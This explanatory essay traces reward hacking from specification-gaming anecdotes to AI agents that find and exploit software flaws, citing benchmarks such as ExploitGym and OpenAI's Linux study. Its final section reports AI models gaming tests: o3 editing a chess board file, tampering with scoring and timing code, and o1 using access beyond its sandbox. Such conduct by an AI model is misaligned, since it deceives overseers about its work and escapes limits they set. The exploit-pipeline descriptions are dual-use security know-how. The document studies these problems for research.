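Researchers met both kinds of flaw when they trained teams of programs to fight small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. In one version, they rewarded damage to enemy units and their shields. Some shields recover, so the programs let them recover and damaged them again instead of killing the units. In a version without such intermediate rewards, the reward rose steadily and the researchers thought training was going well. When they watched the battles, they saw that the programs had moved their units outside the area where the programs could control them. The game's built-in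 AI then took over and fought fairly well.

The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer stepped in. If they had instead subtracted points for leaving the area, Dharna and colleagues would have counted it as a flawed reward, so the distinction between simulator flaws and reward flaws is not sharp.

Lehman and colleagues chose 32 stories about evolutionary algorithms from 90 that researchers had submitted. The table shows five.

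| What earned a high score | What the program did | Where the flaw was | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the block that started lowest, as a measure of jumping | Grew a long pole with a heavy top and swung its foot into the air as it fell | Score | Scores rose nearly tenfold, and the researcher watched the "jumps" |
| Output that matched correct answers stored in files | Deleted the files, after which the test gave every candidate full marks | Testing software | Many perfect scores appeared suddenly, from programs that were still broken |
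| Stopping an aircraft with little force on plane and pilot | Used a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded zero | Simulator | Nearly perfect results came almost at once on a hard problem |
| Winning at five-in-a-row on an endless board | Played a move so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory | Opponents' software | The opponents crashed |
| Eating food and avoiding poison | Ignored the items and ate every second one | Experiment, which always alternated food and poison | The best networks had almost no connections |

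Another story in the collection resembles Volkswagen's emissions software. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves, and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. His system paused at every mutation, timed the mutant in a separate test, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. He made the inputs random, but the organisms evolved to skip the tasks that sped up copying some of the time, so some of them passed the test. He succeeded by comparing each organism with its ancestors during the main experiment. Nobody had designed this deception, so it is a small example of what Schneier feared from an AI that designs engines.

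### A boat race, an arcade game and hide-and-seek

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how a reinforcement learning program played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Its reward was the game's score, which players increase by hitting targets along the course. The researchers had assumed that a program with a high score would also finish the race. Instead, the program found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. The boat kept catching fire, crashing into others and going the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. The exploit needed no software bug. The score alone would have suggested an excellent racer, so only someone who watched the boat would have noticed the problem.

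A program found a bug while playing Q\*bert, a 1980s arcade game in which a character hops around a pyramid of platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained it with a simple evolutionary method, using the game's points as the reward. In each round, the method made 798 slightly altered copies of a neural network, had each play a game, and averaged the 50 best to make the next network. A training run took ten hours on 400 processors.

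One of the resulting networks completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, apparently at random. The game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, far above the previous record of around 24,000. Chrabaszcz and colleagues saw this when they inspected the network's games but could not say what triggered it. The network couldn't reliably repeat it, and 22 of 30 test games ended with a low score. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers, who had made a different version, did not know of the bug.

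In the same experiments, the character also learned to jump off the pyramid when an enemy was beside it, and the enemy followed and died. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the character lost a life but earned enough points to gain another. Lehman and colleagues write that a known bug kept the game from counting the lost life. The trick was a software exploit only if the second account is correct, because the first involves only the game's ordinary rules. Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both accounts.

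*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment that revealed several flaws in its simulator. The researchers trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 while all of them were out of sight and −1 while a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps out of reach.

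After 380 million episodes (complete games), the seekers found a way around this, which surprised the researchers. They climbed from a locked ramp onto a box and "surfed" on it to the shelter. Players moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator allowed this even when they were off the ground, so a seeker could hold the box beneath it and push both along. The hiders learned to make a ramp disappear through the wall by pushing it into a corner at the right angle. In an early version with no outer boundary, hiders had also learned to run away forever behind an object they carried. The researchers responded by adding walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. Packt Hub lists a fourth exploit, in which seekers launched themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

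Little of this showed in the rewards. One team's gain was the other's loss, so the average reward could stay the same while both teams discovered new tricks. OpenAI called reward an insufficient measure of progress in such games, and the researchers had to look at what the players did.

The simulator can also be a learned system. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a program inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the shooting game Doom. The program found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from shooting or put out their fireballs as they formed. These moves do not work in the real game. Training led the program to situations that the network simulated incorrectly, much as an attacker searches for adversarial examples against an image classifier.

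### A definition and a race with numbers

Researchers call all of this reward hacking, and Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. It compares the reward used in training, called the proxy, with a true reward that measures what the designers want. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward it earns on average. Two reward functions are hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ for which

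J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises one reward and lowers the other.

In a hypothetical boat race of at most 200 steps, sailing the course takes 120 steps, earns 100 points and ends the race. A loop beside the starting line gives 5 points every 4 steps, so a boat that stays there goes round 50 times and earns 250 points. The designers want the boat to finish, so the true reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise.

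| Policy | Points (proxy) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sail straight to the finish | 100 | 1 |
| Loop for 80 steps, then finish | 200 | 1 |
| Loop for all 200 steps | 250 | 0 |

Switching from sailing to looping raises the points from 100 to 250 and lowers the true reward from 1 to 0, so the two rewards are hackable. Training uses only the points, so it favours the loop. A bigger prize only partly fixes this. Sailing the course means giving up 30 rounds of the loop, or 150 points, so with a prize above 150 the best policy finishes the course. But it still loops for 80 steps first, because it can collect those points and still win the prize. Designers who want a fast race must remove the loop's points or make the prize shrink with time.

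A proxy that leaves out some detail can be unsafe when a boat's results vary from race to race. Suppose the true reward is 2 for winning, 1 for finishing without winning, and 0 for not finishing, while the proxy gives 1 for any finish. If every boat always does the same thing, the proxy never scores a worse boat above a better one, although it scores all finishers equally. But a boat that wins nine races in ten and sinks in the tenth averages 1.8 in true reward and 0.9 on the proxy, while a slow boat that always finishes without winning averages 1 on both. Switching to the slow boat therefore raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

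Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If a program can choose from all policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. But if the program can choose only from a finite list of policies, safe proxies that differ from the true reward always exist.

The theorem is less alarming in practice than it sounds, because "hackable" means that a harmful switch between policies exists, not that training will make it. The definition also counts cases that hardly matter, such as a policy that gets excellent results but scores low on the proxy, so training would never reach it. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict". *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats it as canonical and repeats the reservation.

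### Why long training finds rare flaws

Suppose a program triggers a certain flaw by chance once in 10,000 episodes. A person who tests the game 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing the flaw, while a program that plays a million episodes will trigger it about 100 times.

Learning makes the difference much larger, because each time exploiting the flaw earns a reward, training makes the actions that exploited it more likely. If every success raised the chance of another by 10%, the first would take about 10,000 episodes, the second about 9,100 more and the third about 8,300 more. After 97 successes and roughly 110,000 episodes, the program would exploit the flaw almost every time. Without learning, it would have exploited the flaw only about 11 times in the same number of episodes. Evolution works similarly, since a creature that gains speed by twitching leaves more descendants that twitch.

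Trial and error finds only flaws that a program can come across by chance. If an exploit needs 20 particular actions in a row, with 10 possible actions at each step, random play produces the sequence on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. Even 380 million episodes are far too few, unless smaller rewards along the way lead the program towards the exploit.

In the dungeon game NetHack, success is so rare that a program rewarded only for success learns nothing. Researchers therefore often use the game's score as the reward, because it also counts small achievements such as killing monsters. In a 2021 contest, many high-scoring programs exploited this by staying near the entrance and killing monsters there instead of going deeper.

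### Will every good optimizer find hacks?

Schneier concluded from examples like these that "any good AI system will naturally find hacks." He argues that an AI will find any loophole in the rules that leads to an acceptable solution, because people never state a goal completely. Someone who asks a friend for coffee doesn't have to tell the friend not to snatch a cup from a stranger, because people share that much context.

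Schneier's claim is too strong if it applies to every system. In the main comparison by Chrabaszcz and colleagues, only one of three training runs on Q\*bert led to the million-point bug, and the other two averaged less than 17,000 points. In the submarine game Seaquest, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting until the oxygen ran out. Schneier could reply that these were not good optimizers, but that would make his claim true almost by definition. Pan and colleagues tried imperfect rewards in nine settings in 2022 and saw reward hacking in five, according to Skalse and colleagues. Collections of anecdotes can't provide such a rate because people don't submit stories about programs that worked as intended.

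The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that stronger optimizers find flaws that weaker ones miss. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, argue that when a task is specified slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate and unwanted solution, while a poorer one stays closer to what the designer intended. Box surfing is consistent with this, since it appeared only after hundreds of millions of games. In some other experiments, the proxy and the true reward rose together at first, so the early results alone would have made the proxy look reliable, but then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising.

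Schneier concedes that his examples of reward hacking came from simulations. Simulations do make hacking easier, because failed attempts have almost no consequences and no physical robot could play 380 million games of hide-and-seek. But evolutionary algorithms have also produced circuits that relied on accidents of real hardware. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to distinguish two signals. It did so perfectly, but only on that chip and at the laboratory's temperature, and it worked less well when he disabled parts that were not connected to the main circuit. Another evolved circuit picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of producing its own.

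Krakovna and colleagues answer the objection differently, treating a simulator bug as one case of a wrong assumption that the designer didn't realize they were making. The designers of a traffic management system, for example, might assume that the road network's software has no security vulnerabilities, and a sufficiently capable program could find one. This was a thought experiment in 2020, but AI agents have since exploited real software that they were not told to attack.

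The other objection is that the designers were at fault. Krakovna and colleagues agree that the cause is a badly specified task, not a defect in the learning algorithm. But knowing who made a mistake doesn't make the next one easier to foresee. The researcher whose creatures swung their feet into the air had chosen their scoring rule to fix an earlier one, which rewarded tall bodies that never moved. Physicists who wanted a low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms got one with every atom at the same point. They corrected their model, but the next solution broke another physical law, and they gave up the collaboration. Lehman and colleagues warn that such mistakes look more predictable afterwards than they were. The Q\*bert bug was also in the game before the researchers trained anything on it.

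If the designers were to blame, they could repair the score or the simulator and start again, and Sims's creatures eventually learned to move in ways that obeyed the laws of physics. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and watching the program is not always enough. In 2017 researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by having people compare video clips of its attempts. The program learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only seemed to be holding the object. The researchers had to add visual cues to help the judges see depth.

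## From automatic bug finders to AI agents that write exploits

The network that scored nearly a million points at Q\*bert found a bug by accident, but security engineers have long had programs that search for bugs. The two main methods are fuzzing and symbolic execution, and AI agents that write exploits still use some of the tools developed for these methods.

### Fuzzing and symbolic execution

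Fuzzers, which found bugs in OpenCV, test a program by running it on randomly altered inputs. They can do this without any information about how the program works, but purely random changes rarely produce an input that gets far into the program's code. Suppose a program rejects every file that doesn't begin with a certain four-byte marker. A byte has 256 possible values, so a random guess at the marker is right about once in 4.3 billion (256⁴) attempts.

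Modern fuzzers do better because they record which parts of the code each input reaches. If the program checks the marker one byte at a time, an input with the right first byte gets slightly further, so the fuzzer keeps it and alters the rest. It then needs about 256 guesses per byte, or roughly 1,000 in all. Sims's creatures evolved in much the same way, but the fuzzer selects inputs that reach new code. If the program compares all four bytes at once, a partly correct guess gets no further than a wrong one, and the fuzzer again needs about 4.3 billion guesses.

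Symbolic execution calculates the input instead of guessing it. The tool runs the program with an unknown, x, in place of real data and records the condition x must meet at each branch. Suppose the program reaches a faulty line only if x is below 500 and 3x + 7 equals 1,000. An equation solver finds the answer, 331, at once, while a fuzzer may never try that number.

Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues (2011), in *AEG*, used the same idea to write exploits automatically. They combined two sets of conditions:

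(the input reaches the flaw) AND (the input gives the attacker control).

Any input that satisfies both is an exploit. However, Wang, Schiller and colleagues point out in *ExploitGym* (2026) that such tools often relied on strong assumptions. For example, a tool might need a known memory layout, or a target with some of its defences switched off. Each two-way branch can also double the number of paths through a program, so 30 branches in a row can produce more than a billion paths.

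### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a hacking contest in Las Vegas in which seven computer systems competed without human help. They all ran the same programs, which the organisers had written for the contest using a simplified operating system. Each system had to find flaws in these programs, patch its own copies, and write exploits that worked against its opponents' copies. A system also lost points if its patches slowed a program down or broke it, so patching everything was a poor strategy.

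The winner was Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, a company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University. Its fuzzer quickly explored the easy parts of a program, and symbolic execution calculated inputs for the branches where the fuzzer got stuck.

Mayhem then entered the contest for human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference, held in Las Vegas the same week, and came last. In his 2021 essay, Schneier guessed that AIs would routinely win such contests in under a decade.

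Mayhem analyzed what the programs did when they ran. It couldn't use the comments, names and manuals that people read to learn what code is supposed to do. Language models can use these, write test programs and operate the older tools.

### How an agent gets from code to exploit

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes a system of agents that works in four stages: discovery, validation, exploitability assessment and patch generation. Other developers' agents do much the same work, though sometimes one agent handles several stages.

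The search for bugs begins with choosing where to look. In OpenAI's system, "scout" agents pick out promising parts of the code for "analyst" agents to read. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method used by Anthropic's researchers. They first have the model rate every file in a project from 1, for files that only define constants, to 5, for files that process raw data from the internet. Then they start many copies of the agent on different files so that the copies don't all find the same bug. The prompt is essentially a request to find a security vulnerability in the program.

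The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong. One of the flaws it found this way was in FFmpeg, the video package that also caused trouble for the Microsoft product described earlier. FFmpeg divides each frame of a video into slices and keeps a table showing which slice each part of the picture belongs to, with 65,535 meaning "no slice yet". But nothing stopped the slice counter from reaching 65,535, and when it did, FFmpeg could not distinguish a real slice from an empty entry and wrote outside its memory.

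Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so a fuzzer that starts from ordinary videos is very unlikely to reach that number. Adding another slice mostly repeats code that has already run, so the fuzzer gets little feedback that favors adding more. Someone reading the code can see the conflict by comparing the counter with the table, but human reviewers had also missed it since a 2010 rewrite turned an older bug into a vulnerability.

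In the validation stage, the agent tests its hypothesis by writing an input that should trigger the flaw, running the program in an isolated environment, and reading the result. If nothing happens, it can add debugging messages to see which code ran, revise the hypothesis, and try again. Anthropic's researchers then ask another copy of the model whether each reported bug is real and interesting, which filters out flaws that would affect almost nobody.

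Turning a crash into an exploit usually takes much more work, because controlling a program is much harder than stopping it. In one test of this stage, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a five-line input that crashed a debugging version of V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. In the ordinary version, the input caused only a harmless error message. The agent worked out which feature of the input mattered and changed it until V8 read past the end of a piece of text, which it confirmed by examining the neighbouring memory. After a direct attempt to read a secret file failed, the agent found a way to read any part of the program's memory, used that to locate certain system functions, and made V8 run a program that revealed the secret. The researchers had switched off several defences, and the agent could not take control when they were on.

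In the last stage, agents draft a patch. The input that triggered the flaw also helps test the patch, because it should no longer work against the repaired program. But a patch can stop the exploit and still break something else. In OpenAI's system, people review the patches before sending them to the software's developers.

### Why a crash is useful feedback

A language model can write a convincing report about a bug that doesn't exist. If experts had to check every report, running a thousand agents would mostly create more work for them. This is much less of a problem for memory errors, because engineers can build the program with a checker that stops it at the first invalid memory access. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, reported 112 Firefox bugs confirmed this way, and all of them were real.

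Exploits have an equally simple test. The examiner puts a random secret, called a flag, where an agent can read it only with privileges it isn't supposed to have. Checking a submitted flag takes seconds and needs no expert, and an agent that submits the right one must have got past the protection somehow.

This makes it practical to search for flaws by running an agent many times. Carlini and colleagues ran theirs about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for less than $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the fair price for the search is the cost of all the runs.

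The same tests can supply a reward for reinforcement learning, with 1 for the right flag and 0 otherwise. An agent that almost never succeeds learns little from this reward, as happened with the first attackers that Wen and colleagues trained to write prompt injections. But exploits have intermediate steps that a reward could also count. An agent can first cause a crash, then read memory it shouldn't, then change memory, and finally take control. Anthropic grades crashes on a similar five-step scale in its tests.

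Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute its skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The UK AI Security Institute also thinks cyberattack skills increasingly emerge as a by-product of such progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. If they are right, developers can't keep models from gaining these skills just by leaving hacking exercises out of training.

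A program that doesn't crash may still be unsafe, because crashes don't reveal every kind of flaw. For example, a shop website may show one customer's orders to another without crashing, so an agent needs some other way to check that the result is wrong.

### Results from 2024 and 2025

Early agents did much better when someone told them what the flaw was. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 flaws that were public but not patched everywhere. The agent had tools such as a command line and web search. Given the public description of each flaw, it exploited 13 of them (87%). The other models they tested and two conventional vulnerability scanners exploited none.

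Without the descriptions, the agent exploited only one of the 15, or 7%, so finding a flaw was evidently harder for it than exploiting one. The sample was small, and because the agent could search the web, some of its success may have come from other people's published material. Still, organisations often take months to install a patch, as Equifax did, and during that time any attacker can read the description.

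Later in 2024, an agent called Big Sleep found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a small database built into phones and browsers. Google's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) describes how the researchers asked the agent to examine recent changes to SQLite for flaws similar to ones that the developers had recently fixed, which gave it a more definite starting point than "find a bug". The flaw was a memory error that an attacker could have exploited. Google reported it in early October, and the developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. The researchers then tried to find the error again with a fuzzer but did not find it in 150 hours of processor time.

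A model can sometimes find bugs without working as an agent. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes using OpenAI's o3 model, without any tools, to find an unknown flaw in the network file-sharing code of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. A model used this way can't run anything to test the bugs it reports, so a person has to separate the real ones from the mistaken ones.

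*CyberGym* (2025) tested agents on a much larger scale, with 1,507 known vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. The agents received a description of each flaw and the unpatched code, and had to write an input that triggered the flaw, but not a working exploit. The researchers also let agents search 431 projects without descriptions, and the agents found 25 zero-days.

DARPA held the final of a second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, in August 2025. This time the software was real, although the organisers had added artificial flaws to it, and teams had to find and patch flaws instead of attacking opponents. The seven finalists combined language models with fuzzers and other conventional tools. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted. Organisers can score planted flaws exactly because they know where the flaws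 are, but planted flaws may be easier to find than those that have survived years of review.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers. Carlini and colleagues tested whether it could turn flaws in Firefox 147 into exploits for the browser's JavaScript engine. Claude Opus 4.6 had found the flaws, and Mozilla had since patched them. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits, whereas Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts when the experiment was first run.

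Another test covered about 7,000 entry points, the places where data enters a program, in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Each model tried each entry point once, and the results were graded on a five-step severity scale. Opus 4.6 caused some 250 crashes on the two lowest steps and only one on the third. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps and a handful on the next two, and it took complete control of ten fully patched programs.

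Mythos Preview found a memory error in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps different customers' programs apart on a shared computer, but could not produce a working exploit for it. The FFmpeg flaw would also be hard to exploit.

Carlini and colleagues reported finding thousands more flaws that the model rated high or critical in severity. Professional reviewers had checked 198 reports by then. They gave the same rating as the model in 89% of cases and were within one level of it in 98%. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched in April, so the researchers withheld the details. For some flaws, they published a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the report that lets outsiders check later that the report has not changed.

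### ExploitGym

ExploitGym, published in May 2026, tests whether AI agents can turn a known flaw into an exploit. Wang and colleagues collected 898 real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each one, an agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. The agent had two hours to gain unauthorized privileges and submit the flag.

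The researchers ran the main test with the standard defences off and the companies' safety filters removed. One standard defence loads a program at a random place in memory, so an attacker can't know in advance where anything is. Another confines damaged data to a restricted area. The researchers then repeated the successful tasks with the standard defences on.

| Model | Captured the flag | Did so with the assigned flaw | Still succeeded with defences on |
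|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |

Wang and colleagues count only exploits of the assigned flaw as successes. By this measure, the two best models succeeded on 157 and 120 of 898 tasks. With the defences on, they still succeeded on 45 and 21 of those tasks, and a single working exploit is enough for an attacker.

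The models differed most clearly on the Linux kernel. GPT-5.5 exploited 22 of the kernel flaws and Mythos Preview exploited 12, while no other model exploited more than one. Many programs share the kernel's memory at once, so its layout is hard to predict. A failed attempt can also crash the whole machine and leave little information about what went wrong.

The models also differed in how well they used extra time. When the researchers extended the limit to six hours, Opus 4.6 made nearly all its progress in the first half hour, while Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after two hours. Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor partly because it often concluded early that a flaw could not be exploited and stopped.

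### 948 flaws in Linux

In October 2026 OpenAI ran its four-stage system on the current Linux kernel. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, unlike Mythos Preview. The agents had to find flaws that let someone with a limited account become root, the account that controls the whole machine.

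Antipov (2026), in *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*, a Russian news article, gives the figures for each stage.

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Choosing where to look | 5,034 places in 2.8 million lines of code, about 7% of the project |
| Discovery | 2,308 suspected flaws in 12 hours |
| Validation | 1,724 reproduced in 30 hours |
| Exploitability | 1,169 working exploits that gained root, and 291 demonstrations of leaked information |
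| After removing duplicates | 948 distinct flaws with a working root exploit |

Some of the suspected flaws that failed validation may have been real, because the system lacked the time or the right conditions to reproduce them. The exploits ran on a standard version of Linux with its usual defences switched on. Those defences included the random placement of the kernel in memory, according to Leong (2026) in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*.

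The October run cost $1,213,430 in computing charges, or about $1,280 per exploitable flaw. In OpenAI's July run, GPT-5.6 Sol found and exploited 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). The October run found almost six times as many flaws for less than two and a half times the money, although the kernel had received three more months of fixes. OpenAI compared the October cost with the prizes that hacking contests have paid for similar exploits, which would value the 948 at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. That comparison is less useful, because nobody has offered to buy them at that price and a buyer who knew there were 948 would presumably pay less for each.

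OpenAI also examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that were new to the outside experts it consulted. The agents therefore did more than apply published techniques to new bugs.

To exploit these flaws from the internet, an attacker must first find another way to run programs on the Linux server, and attackers often do. In the photo service, someone who exploited a bug in the image decoder might at first control only a restricted account, and one of these flaws could then give them the whole server. The agents examined only 7% of the code, and there is no reason to think the other 93% is free of such flaws. However, multiplying 948 by fourteen would not give a sound estimate of the total, because the scouts had looked for the most promising places.

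The title *A thousand fewer paths to root* was premature. By the end of the ten-day study, developers had added fixes for 61 of the 948 flaws to the Linux kernel and were preparing patches for another 43, while 299 were under public discussion. The Linux community did some of this work independently. OpenAI's system had drafted patches for all the flaws, but people checked the findings before reporting them, and the kernel's maintainers then had to review them too.

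### Attacks on whole networks

The Equifax attackers used one exploit to get into the first server, then had to find passwords and move through the network. A cyber range tests whether an agent can do all of this in a simulated network, where it must work through computers, services and vulnerabilities in sequence.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 later also finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6 of 10. That version was also the first model to finish another range, which simulates an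 industrial control system, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

These networks were easier targets than a well-run company's network. AISI acknowledges that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. In a real network, an alert may lead someone to disconnect the machine before the intruder can try again.

OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. OpenAI says a model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

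Another set of tests uses real software and hardware instead of a simulated company. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had success rates of 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the "elite" class. Because GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, the labels seem to be a poor guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model.

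AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured in the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for tasks that models complete with 80% reliability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length by almost three and the second by almost six. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the projections.

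### Do the tests flatter the agents?

A high score on known flaws may partly reflect memory. If a model's training text included an exploit, the model might reproduce it without being able to write one for a new flaw. Carlini and colleagues moved to zero-days partly because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. The thousands of new flaws found in 2026 largely answer this objection for discovery. The Linux study answers it for exploitation too, because the agents wrote working exploits for new flaws.

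ExploitGym gave its agents a lot of help: the location of the flaw, an input that triggered it and, in the main test, targets with none of the standard defences. The researchers also removed safety filters that ordinary users would have met. With OpenAI's default filters on, every attempt by GPT-5.5 failed, and the filter stopped 88.2% of attempts before the model had used any tools. The main scores therefore measure the models' capabilities rather than what a customer could get them to do.

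The same benchmark was too strict in other respects. Each model had one attempt per flaw, while an attacker can try again. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 24%. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, which would put a score of 100% out of reach. The models also succeeded on different tasks. Across all the runs, including the six-hour ones, at least one agent exploited 239 of the flaws, compared with 157 for the best model in two hours.

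Budget also has a large effect. GPT-5.5 spent about $35 on an average ExploitGym task and exploited 11% of the kernel flaws with the defences off. Five months later, OpenAI's system produced root exploits for more than half of the kernel flaws it had reproduced, with the defences on, at about $1,280 each. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later system used a newer model and could choose its own flaws, but they show that a low-budget test can badly underestimate what a well-funded group could do a few months later.

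Tests also stop measuring progress once a model gets the top score. Gooding reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on another benchmark, ExploitBench, so that benchmark can't show how much further the model could have gone or whether the next one is better. The tests so far give little idea of how much active defenders would slow an agent down.

ExploitGym also lowers the scores by counting only exploits of the assigned flaw. Mythos Preview captured 69 flags and GPT-5.5 captured 90 by exploiting other flaws, and none of these count as successes. The rule makes sense for a company that wants to know how dangerous a particular bug is, but an attacker would use any bug that worked.

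Usually the agent had noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one and switched to it. In rarer cases it decided that the assigned flaw could not be exploited and began searching the rest of the program. OpenAI found the same behaviour in an early run of its Linux system, where 20 of 200 successful exploits reached root through an unassigned flaw. The researchers then tightened the check, which had rewarded gaining root even when the agent found an easier way to do it.

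## When AI agents exploit systems without being told to

The Linux agents that reached root through a flaw they hadn't been assigned were still doing roughly what OpenAI had asked. Other agents have exploited the test itself, or computers that had nothing to do with their task. This is reward hacking, like the falling and twitching of Sims's creatures, but a language model can find a flaw deliberately. It can read the scoring program, work out what it checks, and write code that passes without doing the work.

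### Early cases, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI described one of the first cases in its 2024 system card for the o1 model, a report on the tests it ran before release. In one hacking exercise, the model had to break into a target program and read a flag, but the target had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control program on the computer hosting the exercise and used it to start a new copy of the target that printed the flag. OpenAI considered this harmless and close to ordinary troubleshooting, but also noted that the model, faced with an impossible goal, had acquired access nobody had planned to give it.

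*LLMs are Capable of Misaligned Behavior Under Explicit Prohibition and Surveillance* (Ivanov, 2025) describes the case more dramatically, as o1 "attempting to escape Docker", the software that isolates such exercises. The model did gain access to the machine outside, but it used that access only to finish the exercise.

Palisade Research, a non-profit, asked models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program that no language model of the time could beat in normal play. OpenAI's o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs, according to Ward (2026) in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*. OpenAI's later model, o3, hacked the game in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won a normal game.

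Ivanov gave models an impossible quiz in an isolated environment, told them he was monitoring them, and instructed them not to cheat. Some leading models still cheated consistently. This is harder to explain as following instructions than Palisade's result, because Palisade had asked its models to win.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, came across this behavior while trying to measure something else. Its report *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or changing the setup of the task. In one task, o3 had to speed up a piece of code. It found the correct answer that the scoring program had already calculated, returned it, and tampered with the timing so that its code seemed to finish almost instantly.

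METR counted reward hacking in 39 of o3's 128 runs (30%) on a set of research tasks called RE-Bench, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on a broader set called HCAST. The agents could see the scoring code in RE-Bench, which probably explains much of the difference. When METR asked the models about such methods, they disavowed them and showed they knew users would not want them, so Schneier's explanation that AI systems cheat because they don't know what cheating is does not fit these models.

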